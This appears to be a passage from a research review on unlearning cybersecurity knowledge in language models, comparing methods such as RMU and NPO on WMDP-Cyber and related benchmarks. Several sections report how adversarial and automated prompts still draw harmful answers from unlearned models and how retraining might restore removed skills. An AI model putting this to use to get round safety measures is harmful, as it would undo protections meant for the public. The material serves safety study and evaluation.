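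### Surface patterns or program behavior

Nie and colleagues think that a model trained without reasoning learns shortcuts from the surface of the code, while reasoning about what a program does carries over to other kinds of vulnerability because many flaws follow a similar logic. For example, a model that relies on shortcuts might detect a buffer overflow by looking for a call to a function known for unsafe copying. A model that reasons would compare the amount of data with the size of the buffer. It could find SQL injection the same way, by checking what the program assumes about its input.

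This is plausible, and it fits the narrow specialists of 2024 well. But learning to write out an analysis is not enough. On unseen C types, the model trained on raw analyses scored 0.359, while the model that wrote none scored 0.683. The content of the analyses seems to have mattered at least as much as their presence.

Nie and colleagues also added analyses of general coding problems to the training data, but these did not help the model find vulnerabilities. Perhaps the skill that carries over is specific to security, broader than knowledge of one type of flaw but narrower than general programming ability. If so, unlearning could in principle weaken it without making the model a worse programmer. Nie and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Qwen had already learned what the coding data could teach it. In that case, finding vulnerabilities could still depend heavily on ordinary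 programming skill, even if more of the same coding practice doesn't improve it.

Abstract rules also seem to help more than individual cases. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns past vulnerabilities into rules about safe behavior, such as that a program must check that a server's certificate matches the server's name. It then adds relevant rules and cases to the model's prompt. Replacing some of the rules with descriptions of the cases behind them lowered F1 from 45.0% to 36.5%.

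Zhu and colleagues then compared common and rare types. They ranked 62 CWE types by their frequency in the test data and counted how often a system both flagged a vulnerable function and gave the right cause. VulInstruct did this for 38.4% of functions in the more common half of the types and 28.8% in the rarer half. GPTLens, which uses the same underlying model without the rules, got 25.8% and 24.9%, so VulInstruct led by 12.6 points on common types and 3.9 on rare ones. The rarer half contains only about 35 of the 419 vulnerable functions, so the lead there is one or two functions. A type can also be rare in the test data but well covered by the rules, so this doesn't really test unseen types.

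Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, come closer to the ideal design because they report scores with and without their method. They had GPT-4o condense 704 known flaws and their fixes into guidelines for each type of flaw. For each programming task, RESCUE adds the most relevant guidelines and an example of secure code to the model's prompt. Shi and Zhang measured the share of programs that both worked and passed a security check. On 42 tasks involving types of flaw absent from the collection, that share rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points across five models, with gains from 0.9 to 6.7 points. On 52 tasks involving types in the collection, the average gain was 8.7 points.

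The ratio of the two averages is 0.45, which suggests fairly strong transfer. But the ratio ranges from 0.09 to 0.74 across four of the models, and it is meaningless for the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, because that model improved on the absent types and got slightly worse on the covered ones. Also, a gain of 3.9 points on 42 tasks is fewer than two extra tasks.

VulInstruct and RESCUE leave the model's weights unchanged in these tests, so the results show that advice about one type of vulnerability can help with another, not that a model stores the two skills together. Shi and Zhang suggest that related types share patterns, that many guidelines apply widely, and that the added text may prompt a model to use knowledge it already has. If the last explanation is the main one, the model has learned very little from the guidelines.

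All five studies test vulnerability finding or secure coding, and none reports how well models exploit each type of flaw. The pattern could be quite different for exploit development, because overflow and use-after-free exploits face many of the same defenses, so practice with one might help more with the other.

### Why forgetting need not mirror learning

Suppose the evidence for transfer were much stronger. It would still not follow that removing one skill weakens the other. In a deliberately simple model, a score is the sum of a part that two types share and a part specific to each type:

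$$\text{overflow} = s + a, \qquad \text{use-after-free} = s + b$$

Training on overflow might raise *s* by 10 points and *a* by 20. The overflow score then rises by 30 and the use-after-free score by 10, a ratio of 0.33. A developer who later wants to lower the overflow score by 30 can do it in many ways. The table shows three, with invented numbers.

| Change | Shared part | Overflow part | Overflow score | Use-after-free score | Ratio |
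|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on overflow | +10 | +20 | +30 | +10 | 0.33 |
| Removal from the overflow part | 0 | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal from both parts | −10 | −20 | −30 | −10 | 0.33 |
| Removal from the shared part | −30 | 0 | −30 | −30 | 1 |

The learning experiment is compatible with all three kinds of removal. Which one happens depends on the unlearning method and the retain set. Including secure coding in the retain set would tend to push the ratio toward zero.

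Real skills are probably more like a chain of steps than a sum, which makes the difference between learning and removal greater. To find an overflow, a model has to follow the data through the program, work out how large it can get, and recognize that the buffer is too small. If the model is weak at following data, practice on overflows can improve that step and so help it find many other types of vulnerability. But a developer who wants the model to stop finding overflows only has to break one step. If unlearning breaks only the last step, the model can still follow data as well as before, and it may be just as good at finding use-after-free bugs.

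The models' starting points also differ. The experiments here that changed a model's weights used models with up to 7 billion parameters, and all of those models had plenty to learn. A developer who uses unlearning would start with a much more capable model, which may have had extensive training on every common type of flaw. Skills that reinforced each other early in training may since have become largely independent.

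Weak transfer in learning also doesn't guarantee that unlearning or suppression will affect only the targeted type of vulnerability. A crude unlearning method can damage the whole model, and refusals can spread between types that have no skill in common.

Transfer in learning is more direct evidence about recovery. If practice with overflows makes a model better at handling use-after-free flaws, then retraining an unlearned model on overflows might also restore some of its use-after-free skill, even if unlearning removed the two skills separately.

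## How evenly does unlearning remove cyber knowledge?

Most unlearning experiments in cybersecurity have targeted the whole subject at once. Their forget sets mix phishing, malware, password cracking, buffer overflows and SQL injection, so the results can't show whether removing one exploit class weakens another, only whether the topics decline together. If some topics survive almost intact, they probably don't depend on a single skill that the method destroyed. An even decline is harder to interpret because the training targeted every topic directly.

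Most of the results come from gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and representation misdirection. Each method uses a different forget term in the two-part objective described earlier, and the choice of term probably affects how evenly the method removes knowledge.

### Gradient ascent

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent does the same on the forget set, but moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. As a forget term for the program to minimize,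 this is

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set, $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for text *y* after text *x*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set.

This term has no lower limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, one with 0.01 contributes −4.6, and one with 0.0001 contributes −9.2, so training can always lower the term further by making unlikely text even less likely. The gradient also grows as a token becomes less likely. Models compute a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient for the correct token's raw score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The gradient is therefore 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. As a result,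 topics that have begun to deteriorate may deteriorate faster, while those the model predicts well may take longer to decline.

In their survey of unlearning methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Developers usually combine gradient ascent with one of two retain terms. *Retain training* is ordinary training on the retain set. *Output matching* penalizes the model when its predictions on the retain set differ from those of the original model.

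### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by comparing the model with its original version. For each forget passage, let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to the passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, use the forget term

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\right]$$

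where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that they fix at 0.1. The two forms are equal because σ(−β log *r*) is 1/(1 + *r*^β). As the passage becomes very unlikely, *r* approaches zero and so does the loss, so this term does have a floor.

Differentiating the loss shows how NPO treats individual passages. Each one gets the same push as under gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

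$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start *r* is 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin identically. If unlearning then makes each token of a 100-token passage 37% less likely, *r* falls to about 10⁻²⁰, *r*^0.1 to 0.01, and the weight to 0.02. From then on this passage barely affects the updates, which come mainly from passages that the model still predicts well. Gradient ascent would keep lowering the probability of both kinds of passage. If this holds in practice, NPO should remove topics more evenly than gradient ascent.

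### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, changes a model's activations instead of working directly on its output probabilities. Its two terms are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_u(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_u(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

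and the full loss is $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The symbols have these meanings:

- $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget set and the retain set, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are passages from them, and $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of tokens in those passages.
- $M_u(t)$ is the activation that the model in training produces for token *t* at one chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ is the activation of an unchanged copy of the original model.
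- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length one, which the program draws once and then keeps.
- *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies.
- α sets the balance between the two terms, as λ did in the earlier formula.
- The double bars with the exponent 2 mean squared distance.

The forget term moves the activations for all hazardous text toward one meaningless point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. That point lies far from zero, and Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing activations that large. The retain term keeps activations for harmless text where they were. Training measures both terms at a single layer and changes only that layer and the two before it.

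RMU uses the same target for every forget passage, so its design does not distinguish overflows from phishing. But it can leave harmless text alone only if the altered layers respond differently to that text than to the forget passages. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set because RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set. Attack manuals are easiest to tell from Wikipedia by their general subject, so a model trained on that contrast could lose cybersecurity knowledge fairly evenly, including the harmless parts.

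### One score for a whole field

The standard test is WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the 3,668-question WMDP benchmark that Li and colleagues published. *ICCU* (2026) reports that WMDP-Cyber has 1,987 questions. Many of them concern the stage at which attackers find vulnerabilities and prepare exploits. To check that a model has kept its other knowledge, researchers usually also run MMLU, a general test with 57 subjects from history to medicine.

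In the original 2024 experiment, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 44.0% to 28.2% on WMDP-Cyber, where guessing gives 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The most effective of three earlier methods left WMDP-Cyber at 35.0% and lowered MMLU by 17 points. Probes trained on the activations of the RMU model recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. Despite the small change in the MMLU average, accuracy on its introductory computer security questions dropped sharply, while accuracy on college computer science held up. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the Wikipedia retain set, which contained no examples of harmless security knowledge to preserve.

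More recent methods bring WMDP-Cyber accuracy down almost to chance. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, lowered Zephyr-7B from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. They call the method unlearning, but it is a form of suppression because it never changes the weights. It sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and computes a direction in activation space for each cluster. A small separate model compares each question with the clusters. If one is similar enough, the system turns the main model's activations away from that cluster's direction. Otherwise the main model runs as usual. Whether suppressing knowledge of overflows also suppresses knowledge of use-after-free flaws would depend mostly on how similar the small model rates the two kinds of question, and only partly on how the main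 model represents the two skills.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared RMU with representation rerouting and erasure of language memory (ELM) after a search for good settings. Representation rerouting pushes activations for hazardous text away from their original directions, and ELM trains the model to write as if it knew little about the subject. The table gives some results with WMDP's own forget set, in percent correct.

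| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 41.5 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 24.4 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 26.5 | 55.7 | 43.0 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouting | 26.0 | 55.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 24.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 |

All four altered models score close to chance on WMDP-Cyber, but their results on introductory security range from almost no loss to chance-level scores. The method alone doesn't explain this range, since RMU preserved that knowledge in Mistral-7B but reduced Llama-3-8B to chance. The Mistral result is surprising because Zephyr-7B, which lost much of that knowledge in the 2024 experiment, is a version of Mistral-7B. The later experiment used different settings and a newer version of the model, and either could explain the difference.

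The Mistral result is at least evidence that a model can lose the answers to hazardous questions and keep introductory security knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also tried a much cruder forget set, made by asking GPT-4o-mini to list key facts about cybersecurity. With RMU, this lowered Mistral-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber to 23.0%, so the effect spread from general facts to expert questions that the researchers had not used to write the forget set. The same approach lowered Llama-3-8B's score only to 39.9%.

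A model can score near chance overall and still retain knowledge of one topic. Suppose 100 of the 1,987 questions were about SQL injection. A model that guessed on everything else could answer 54 of those 100 correctly and still score 26.5% overall, about what Turani and colleagues reported. Before unlearning, a model that averaged 43% overall might well have done no better on the SQL injection questions.

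*UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines a model's accuracies on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into one number, the square root of the average of their squares. The 2024 RMU model, which scored 31.2% in biology and 28.2% in cybersecurity, would get 29.7. A model that scored 25.0% and 33.8% would get the same number despite keeping noticeably more cyber knowledge.

### Splitting the score by domain

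Lang and colleagues built a test, UNCD-Cyber, to see what such totals hide. They started with cyber threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. GPT-4o rated each report from 0 to 5 for practical attack detail. Reports rated 5 supplied a forget set of about 4,900 text samples, and reports rated below 2 supplied a retain set of about 8,300. The researchers dropped the reports in between to keep the two sets distinct. The unlearning objective therefore doesn't cover text with moderate attack detail, which probably includes much of what defenders read.

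The test questions cover 100 techniques in 13 domains from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers operate, though the paper's appendix lists 14 domains. Each domain is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges or avoiding detection. GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions on single techniques and 8,000 harder ones, which describe a scenario and involve two techniques on average. Seven doctoral students reviewed the questions. Another 2,000 questions test harmless computer science, such as data structures and operating systems.

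When a model misses a question that involves two domains, the wrong answer doesn't reveal which domain was the problem. Lang and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from educational testing, cognitive diagnosis, which estimates a student's separate skills from a pattern of right and wrong answers. One version predicts the chance that student *s* answers question *e* correctly as

$$\hat{y}_{se} = \sigma\big(f((\theta_s - \beta_e) \odot Q_e)\big)$$

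In this formula, $\theta_s$ lists the student's skill in each domain, and $\beta_e$ lists the question's difficulty in each. $Q_e$ has a 1 for every domain the question tests and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so untested domains drop out. The function *f* rises with skill, and σ turns the result into a probability. A fitting program adjusts the skills and difficulties until the predictions match the real answers. The "students" were the original models and copies saved at four points during each unlearning run.

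Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Six used either gradient ascent or NPO, each tested alone, with retain training, and with output matching. The other two were RMU and the task-vector method, which involves training a copy of the model further on the forget set, then moving the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the copy's change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on attack questions, computer science (CS) questions and MMLU.

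| Method | Llama-3: attack | Llama-3: CS | Llama-3: MMLU | Mistral: attack | Mistral: CS | Mistral: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent + output matching | 56.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
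| NPO | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| NPO + output matching | 57.4 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| Task vector | 56.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 25.8 |

No method removed most of the attack knowledge while leaving everything else intact. Many of the altered models were also useless for conversation. On a fluency test with a maximum of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 5.62 before unlearning. It scored 5.39 after RMU, 5.18 after NPO with retain training and 3.97 after gradient ascent with retain training. The other five methods lowered its score to about 1, the score for incoherent text. Mistral-7B scored only 1.71 before unlearning, so its fluency results are uninformative.

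RMU's weak result is surprising because Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of a version of Llama-3-8B to chance on WMDP-Cyber. Lang and colleagues reused the settings that Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, while Zhu and colleagues searched for settings that suited each model. Poor settings seem the most likely explanation, though the forget sets and questions also differ.

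### Similar totals, different remnants

The domain estimates for Llama-3-8B show that some methods removed skill much more evenly than others. Gradient ascent with retain training reduced skill in command and control (how attackers direct the machines they have taken over) far more than in other domains, and left some skill in collection (gathering the data they want to steal). NPO with retain training reduced skill more evenly across domains. One would expect this from NPO's loss, because its weights shift the training toward whatever the model still knows.

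But the comparison isn't fair, because gradient ascent lowered the score on attack questions by 45 points and NPO lowered it by only 12. A smaller drop leaves less room for differences between topics. Lang and colleagues also note that NPO left reconnaissance largely unaffected, which suggests that its decline wasn't uniform.

The two versions with output matching make a better comparison because their total scores are almost the same (56.3% for gradient ascent and 57.4% for NPO). Gradient ascent mainly reduced knowledge of resource development, in which attackers acquire servers, accounts and tools, while NPO weakened several domains. NPO's removal again looks more even, although the total scores fell by only about five points and neither model could hold a conversation afterward.

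The lowest scores are especially hard to interpret. Guessing should give about 25%, yet gradient ascent with retain training left Llama-3-8B at 16.8%. Perhaps a damaged model tends to keep picking the same letter, and GPT-4o put the right answers under some letters more often than others. That would also explain why gradient ascent alone scored 16.0% on the computer science questions, which GPT-4o also wrote, but 28.6% on MMLU, which it didn't. Some of the apparent differences between domains could then come from the positions of the right answers rather than from what the model remembered.

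Removing more cyber knowledge also did more damage to performance on harmless computer science questions. On Llama-3-8B, the collateral loss ratio defined earlier was 0.60 after gradient ascent with retain training and 0.16 after NPO with retain training. NPO's ratio rose to 0.46 on Mistral-7B, where it removed 32 points, compared with 12 on Llama-3-8B. NPO may therefore have looked precise on Llama-3-8B partly because it removed so little. The retain set consisted of threat reports with little attack detail, so it can't have done much to protect subjects like data structures and computer organization.

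### Going back for what remains

Lang and colleagues then used the domain estimates to target a second round of unlearning. They picked models that still scored well above chance on attack questions and looked for a domain in which each had kept a lot of skill. For Llama-3-8B, this was privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than one should have) after four of the eight methods. For Mistral-7B, it was initial access (getting into a network) after three. With GPT-4o's help, they prepared extra forget data on that domain and continued the unlearning.

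Skill in the chosen domain fell. In an earlier version of their paper, Lang and colleagues also mention a slight loss of general usefulness, which they leave out of the published version. The second round is the closest they come to testing transfer, because it targets one domain in a model that still has skill in others. A decline in initial access along with privilege escalation would have been evidence that unlearning spreads between stages of an attack, but they discuss only the chosen domains.

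### Attack domains and exploit classes

None of this measures transfer between exploit classes, because the forget set covered many of them. For example, the instructions given to GPT-4o for rating the reports listed both buffer overflows and SQL injection as attack content.

The ATT&CK domains also divide the subject differently from the CWE, by stage of attack rather than type of weakness. An attacker might use a buffer overflow to get into a network or to gain higher privileges once inside, and SQL injection to get in or to collect data. A model could lose everything it knew about overflows and keep everything about SQL injection, and the domain estimates might still show a fairly uniform decline. The unevenness that Lang and colleagues found is at most evidence that unlearning can remove more knowledge about some stages of an attack than about others.

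Answering questions also differs greatly from exploiting software. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to use its knowledge. Conversely, a model that has forgotten a fact may be able to look it up, which matters more now that models have learned to work with tools. Shankar and colleagues also found no method that produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, a standard they consider necessary for protection against hazardous knowledge.

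A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that unlearns one CWE type and tests the others, although a single search could easily miss one. RippleBench has a similar aim, measuring how unlearning affects topics at different distances from its target, but it uses biology questions. A direct test would have to unlearn a single class, such as buffer overflow, and keep its neighbors out of both the forget set and the retain set. It would also have to measure vulnerability finding and exploit development for every class, along with secure coding, before and after unlearning. BenchVul could already serve as the test of vulnerability finding.

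## How far does unlearning spread beyond its target?

No direct test on exploit classes exists yet, but researchers have measured spread in other subjects. In some experiments the effect drops off just beyond the target, while in others it reaches nearly everything the researchers tested. Much of the difference comes from how each experiment defines forgetting.

### Ripples through biology

The most detailed measurements come from a biology benchmark with 352,961 multiple-choice questions. To build it, researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 name the main topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which produced 584 seed topics, such as anthrax and ricin. For each seed, a search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning, and Claude wrote five questions about each article. For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include other influenza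 viruses, ranks 50 to 100 include more distant viruses such as enteroviruses, and ranks beyond 500 include lists of films.

A *ripple curve* plots the average loss of accuracy against this semantic distance:

$$R(d) = A_{\text{before}}(d) - A_{\text{after}}(d)$$

Here $A(d)$ is the percentage of correct answers at distance *d*. Dividing $R(d)$ by the loss on the target gives the transfer ratio defined earlier. If unlearning affected only its target, the curve would drop to zero immediately, while general damage would make it nearly flat.

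The researchers tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. In all eight, accuracy fell most near the target and less with distance, though some of the drop remained beyond rank 50. Two methods lowered accuracy near the target by more than 25% relative to the original model: gradient ascent with retain training, and tamper attack resistance, which aims to make unlearning hard to reverse. They also lowered accuracy the most far from the target. Representation rerouting lowered accuracy less near the target and left it almost unchanged on distant topics. In general, methods that caused larger drops near the target also caused larger drops elsewhere.

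The curves were nearly identical in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so the researchers conclude that the shape of the curves depends on the method rather than the model. The evidence is fairly limited, because the comparison covers only ELM and RMU, the extra RMU runs used only Zephyr-7B, and Zephyr-7B is a version of Mistral-7B. The conclusion also fits poorly with the cybersecurity results of Zhu and colleagues, in which RMU's side effects differed sharply between Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

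Some of the loss near each seed may be direct unlearning rather than spread, because the unlearning targeted hazardous biology as a whole. An article close to anthrax may cover plague, for example, which was also a target. Measuring how far unlearning anthrax spreads would require a model that had unlearned only anthrax.

The distances are also rough. When crowd workers judged which of two articles was closer to a seed, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one article was in the top ten and the other was far away, but only about half the time if both were distant. Distances based on Wikipedia would be even less reliable for exploit classes. Articles on buffer overflow and SQL injection share a lot of vocabulary about attackers and vulnerabilities, although the flaws have little in common in their code. A ripple curve for exploits would need a different measure of distance, such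 as CWE family or stage of attack.

After unlearning, the models did much better on questions about the closest topics than on the original WMDP questions. The researchers take this as a sign that unlearning often suppresses particular examples and leaves the underlying concept mostly in place. They give no single figure for the gap. The gap appears with most methods, but is substantially smaller when they measure distance by text similarity instead of rank. Badly written questions probably don't explain the gap, since the crowd workers' accuracy hardly changed with distance.

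But the gap is between final scores, not losses, and WMDP's expert questions are probably harder than questions about facts in Wikipedia. If a model drops from 70% to 30% on WMDP and from 85% to 64% on nearby topics, the final scores differ by 34 points but the losses differ by only 19. The answer key is also a problem, because the right answer is B or C in 82% of the generated questions. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the measured losses, since the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. However, a damaged model that always picked the same letter, as Lang and colleagues' models may have done, would score 44% if it picked C but only 8% if it picked D.

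If at least part of the gap is real, a model's scores on a standard set of overflow questions, for example, could collapse after unlearning while the model kept much of what it knew about overflows. It would then probably keep even more of what it knew about use-after-free flaws.

### From theft to bomb-making

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, found much wider spread. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, then used a random 100 for training and the other 100 to test for spread. For each training request, they generated a harmful answer to unlearn and a refusal to replace it. They also added 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve the model's general skills.

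The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from two of their models when requests came with handwritten adversarial prompts that had not appeared in training. The ratio, calculated from their results, is the drop on untrained requests divided by the drop on trained ones.

| Model and method | Trained requests | Untrained requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmless data only | 73.2 | 74.2 | – |
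| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 23.2 | 27.3 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 9.7 | 14.6 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouting | 5.3 | 7.4 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO with refusals | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless data only | 65.4 | 67.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal training | 56.0 | 54.3 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rerouting | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO with refusals | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.03 |

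Under every unlearning method, untrained requests improved about as much as trained ones. The same held for larger models. In Qwen2.5-32B, NPO with refusals reduced harmful answers to untrained requests from 42.7% to 0.2%. But ordinary refusal training spread just as fully in Mistral-7B, so wide spread isn't peculiar to unlearning. What set the unlearning methods apart was how well they held up against adversarial prompts. (The 1.44 for refusal training in Llama-3.1-8B rests on a drop of only nine points and means little.)

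Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers. When they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions, answers to harmful requests formed a cluster separate from harmless answers, even when the harmful answers covered different subjects. They argue that pushing the model away from some members of the cluster also pushes it away from the rest. Harmful answers also share phrases and steps. Many open with a line like "Here's a plan", and advice to use false identity papers turns up in answers to quite different requests.

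The method did worse where harmful answers have less in common. After NPO with refusals, an automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompt still got harmful answers to 15% of requests left out of training from Llama-3.1-8B and 26% from Mistral-7B. Many of the failures were open-ended requests, such as one for an article denying the scale of a genocide, which a model can write in many ways. Zhang and colleagues found two other kinds of failure on 240 questions from another safety test. Some requests were implicitly harmful, such as one to sort people's profiles by nationality, which leads to biased output. For others, whether the request was harmful depended on the user's purpose or the developer's policy.

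Exploit requests probably fall on both sides of this line. Working exploits for overflow and use-after-free flaws are fairly definite things with similar steps, so it would be unsurprising if unlearning spread between them. But exploit requests are also policy-dependent, because a security professional and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't fully support their paper's title. Because they split the requests at random, the training half covered many kinds of harm, and most test requests probably closely resembled some in training. To show that unlearning theft also removes bomb-making, they would have had to train on theft alone. A cybersecurity experiment with the same design would include overflows and SQL injection in both the training and test halves, so it couldn't show whether unlearning one class of exploit affects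 another.

How much unlearning affects a model's answers to harmless questions depends on the questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as what legal uses a virtual private network has. After NPO with refusals, Llama-3.1-8B gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral-7B to 99%. But on a separate set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.8% to 7.2% for Mistral-7B. The second test is more relevant to defenders, because many questions in defensive security work resemble harmful ones.

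### Lost recall and lost compliance

The biology and theft results seem to conflict, since the effect fades with distance in biology but hardly fades in theft. Different methods can't fully explain this, because both experiments included rerouting. The different forget sets may explain some of it. The more important difference is that the biology benchmark tests recall, or whether a model can pick the right fact, while HarmBench tests compliance, or whether it carries out a harmful request. A model can stop complying with a whole category of requests and still know everything it would need to fulfill them.

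Zhang and colleagues do offer evidence that knowledge was lost as well. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable and high when it finds the text surprising:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. After NPO with refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on harmful answers to untrained requests rose from 1.7 to about 589,000. In other words, the typical probability of each token fell from more than one half to less than two in a million.

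The model may still have the facts despite that dramatic change. In an answer about compromising a high-security laboratory, the probability of one token in the stock opening "Here are some ways" fell from 0.230 to less than one in ten billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a token in a similar opening fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The model could still begin a list but had learned not to begin one in answer to a harmful request, and the same learning could lower the probability of every fact that followed.

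Scores on MMLU fell only from 67.8% to 67.4%, but few of its questions cover the subjects of the harmful requests. To distinguish lost knowledge from reduced compliance, researchers could ask the altered models factual questions about the untrained subjects, preferably worded so that a refusal would make no sense. If accuracy held up, the spread was in compliance.

Both results could easily be true of the same model when the target is a class of exploits. After unlearning overflow exploits, the model might decline to write use-after-free exploits but still explain correctly how such flaws arise. The transfer ratio could then be close to 1 when measured by compliance and close to 0 when measured by recall. Compliance measures what an ordinary user can get from the model today, but recall is needed to judge whether an attacker could bring the skill back.

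### Shared gradients in private data

Neither experiment explains well why some untargeted knowledge is damaged more than the rest. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation using private data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and emails from the energy company Enron so that it memorized personal details such as people's addresses. They then unlearned 20% of these details with 19 methods and tested the model on both these details and the other 80%.

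Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail for 14.5% of direct questions. After gradient ascent, it did so for 0.49% of the targeted details and 0.43% of the untargeted ones, a transfer ratio of 1.00. After NPO, the rate was 0.49% for both. Performance on news questions hardly changed after gradient ascent, so general damage can't account for the drop.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which untargeted details the model would forget most thoroughly. The best predictor was similarity between gradients, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Similarity between activations was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.36. A person's position in the network of who emailed whom had almost no relation to forgetting (a correlation of −0.05).

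A short calculation shows why gradients should matter. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on passage A and $g_B$ the gradient on passage B. One step of gradient ascent on A changes the weights by $\eta g_A$, where η is a small step size. The loss on B then changes by approximately

$$L_B(\theta + \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the dot product is positive, making A less likely also makes B less likely. If it is zero, B is unaffected, and if it is negative, B becomes more likely. So for a single small step, a link between gradient similarity and forgetting is almost mathematically guaranteed. The experiment shows that the link also holds over a full unlearning run, in which the weights move much farther and the approximation could have failed.

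Chen and colleagues deliberately used the dot product, which depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. This is a weakness because an untargeted detail that the model hasn't learned well can have a large gradient, and therefore a high score, even if it has no special connection to the targeted details. Comparing only the gradients' directions would help separate these effects.

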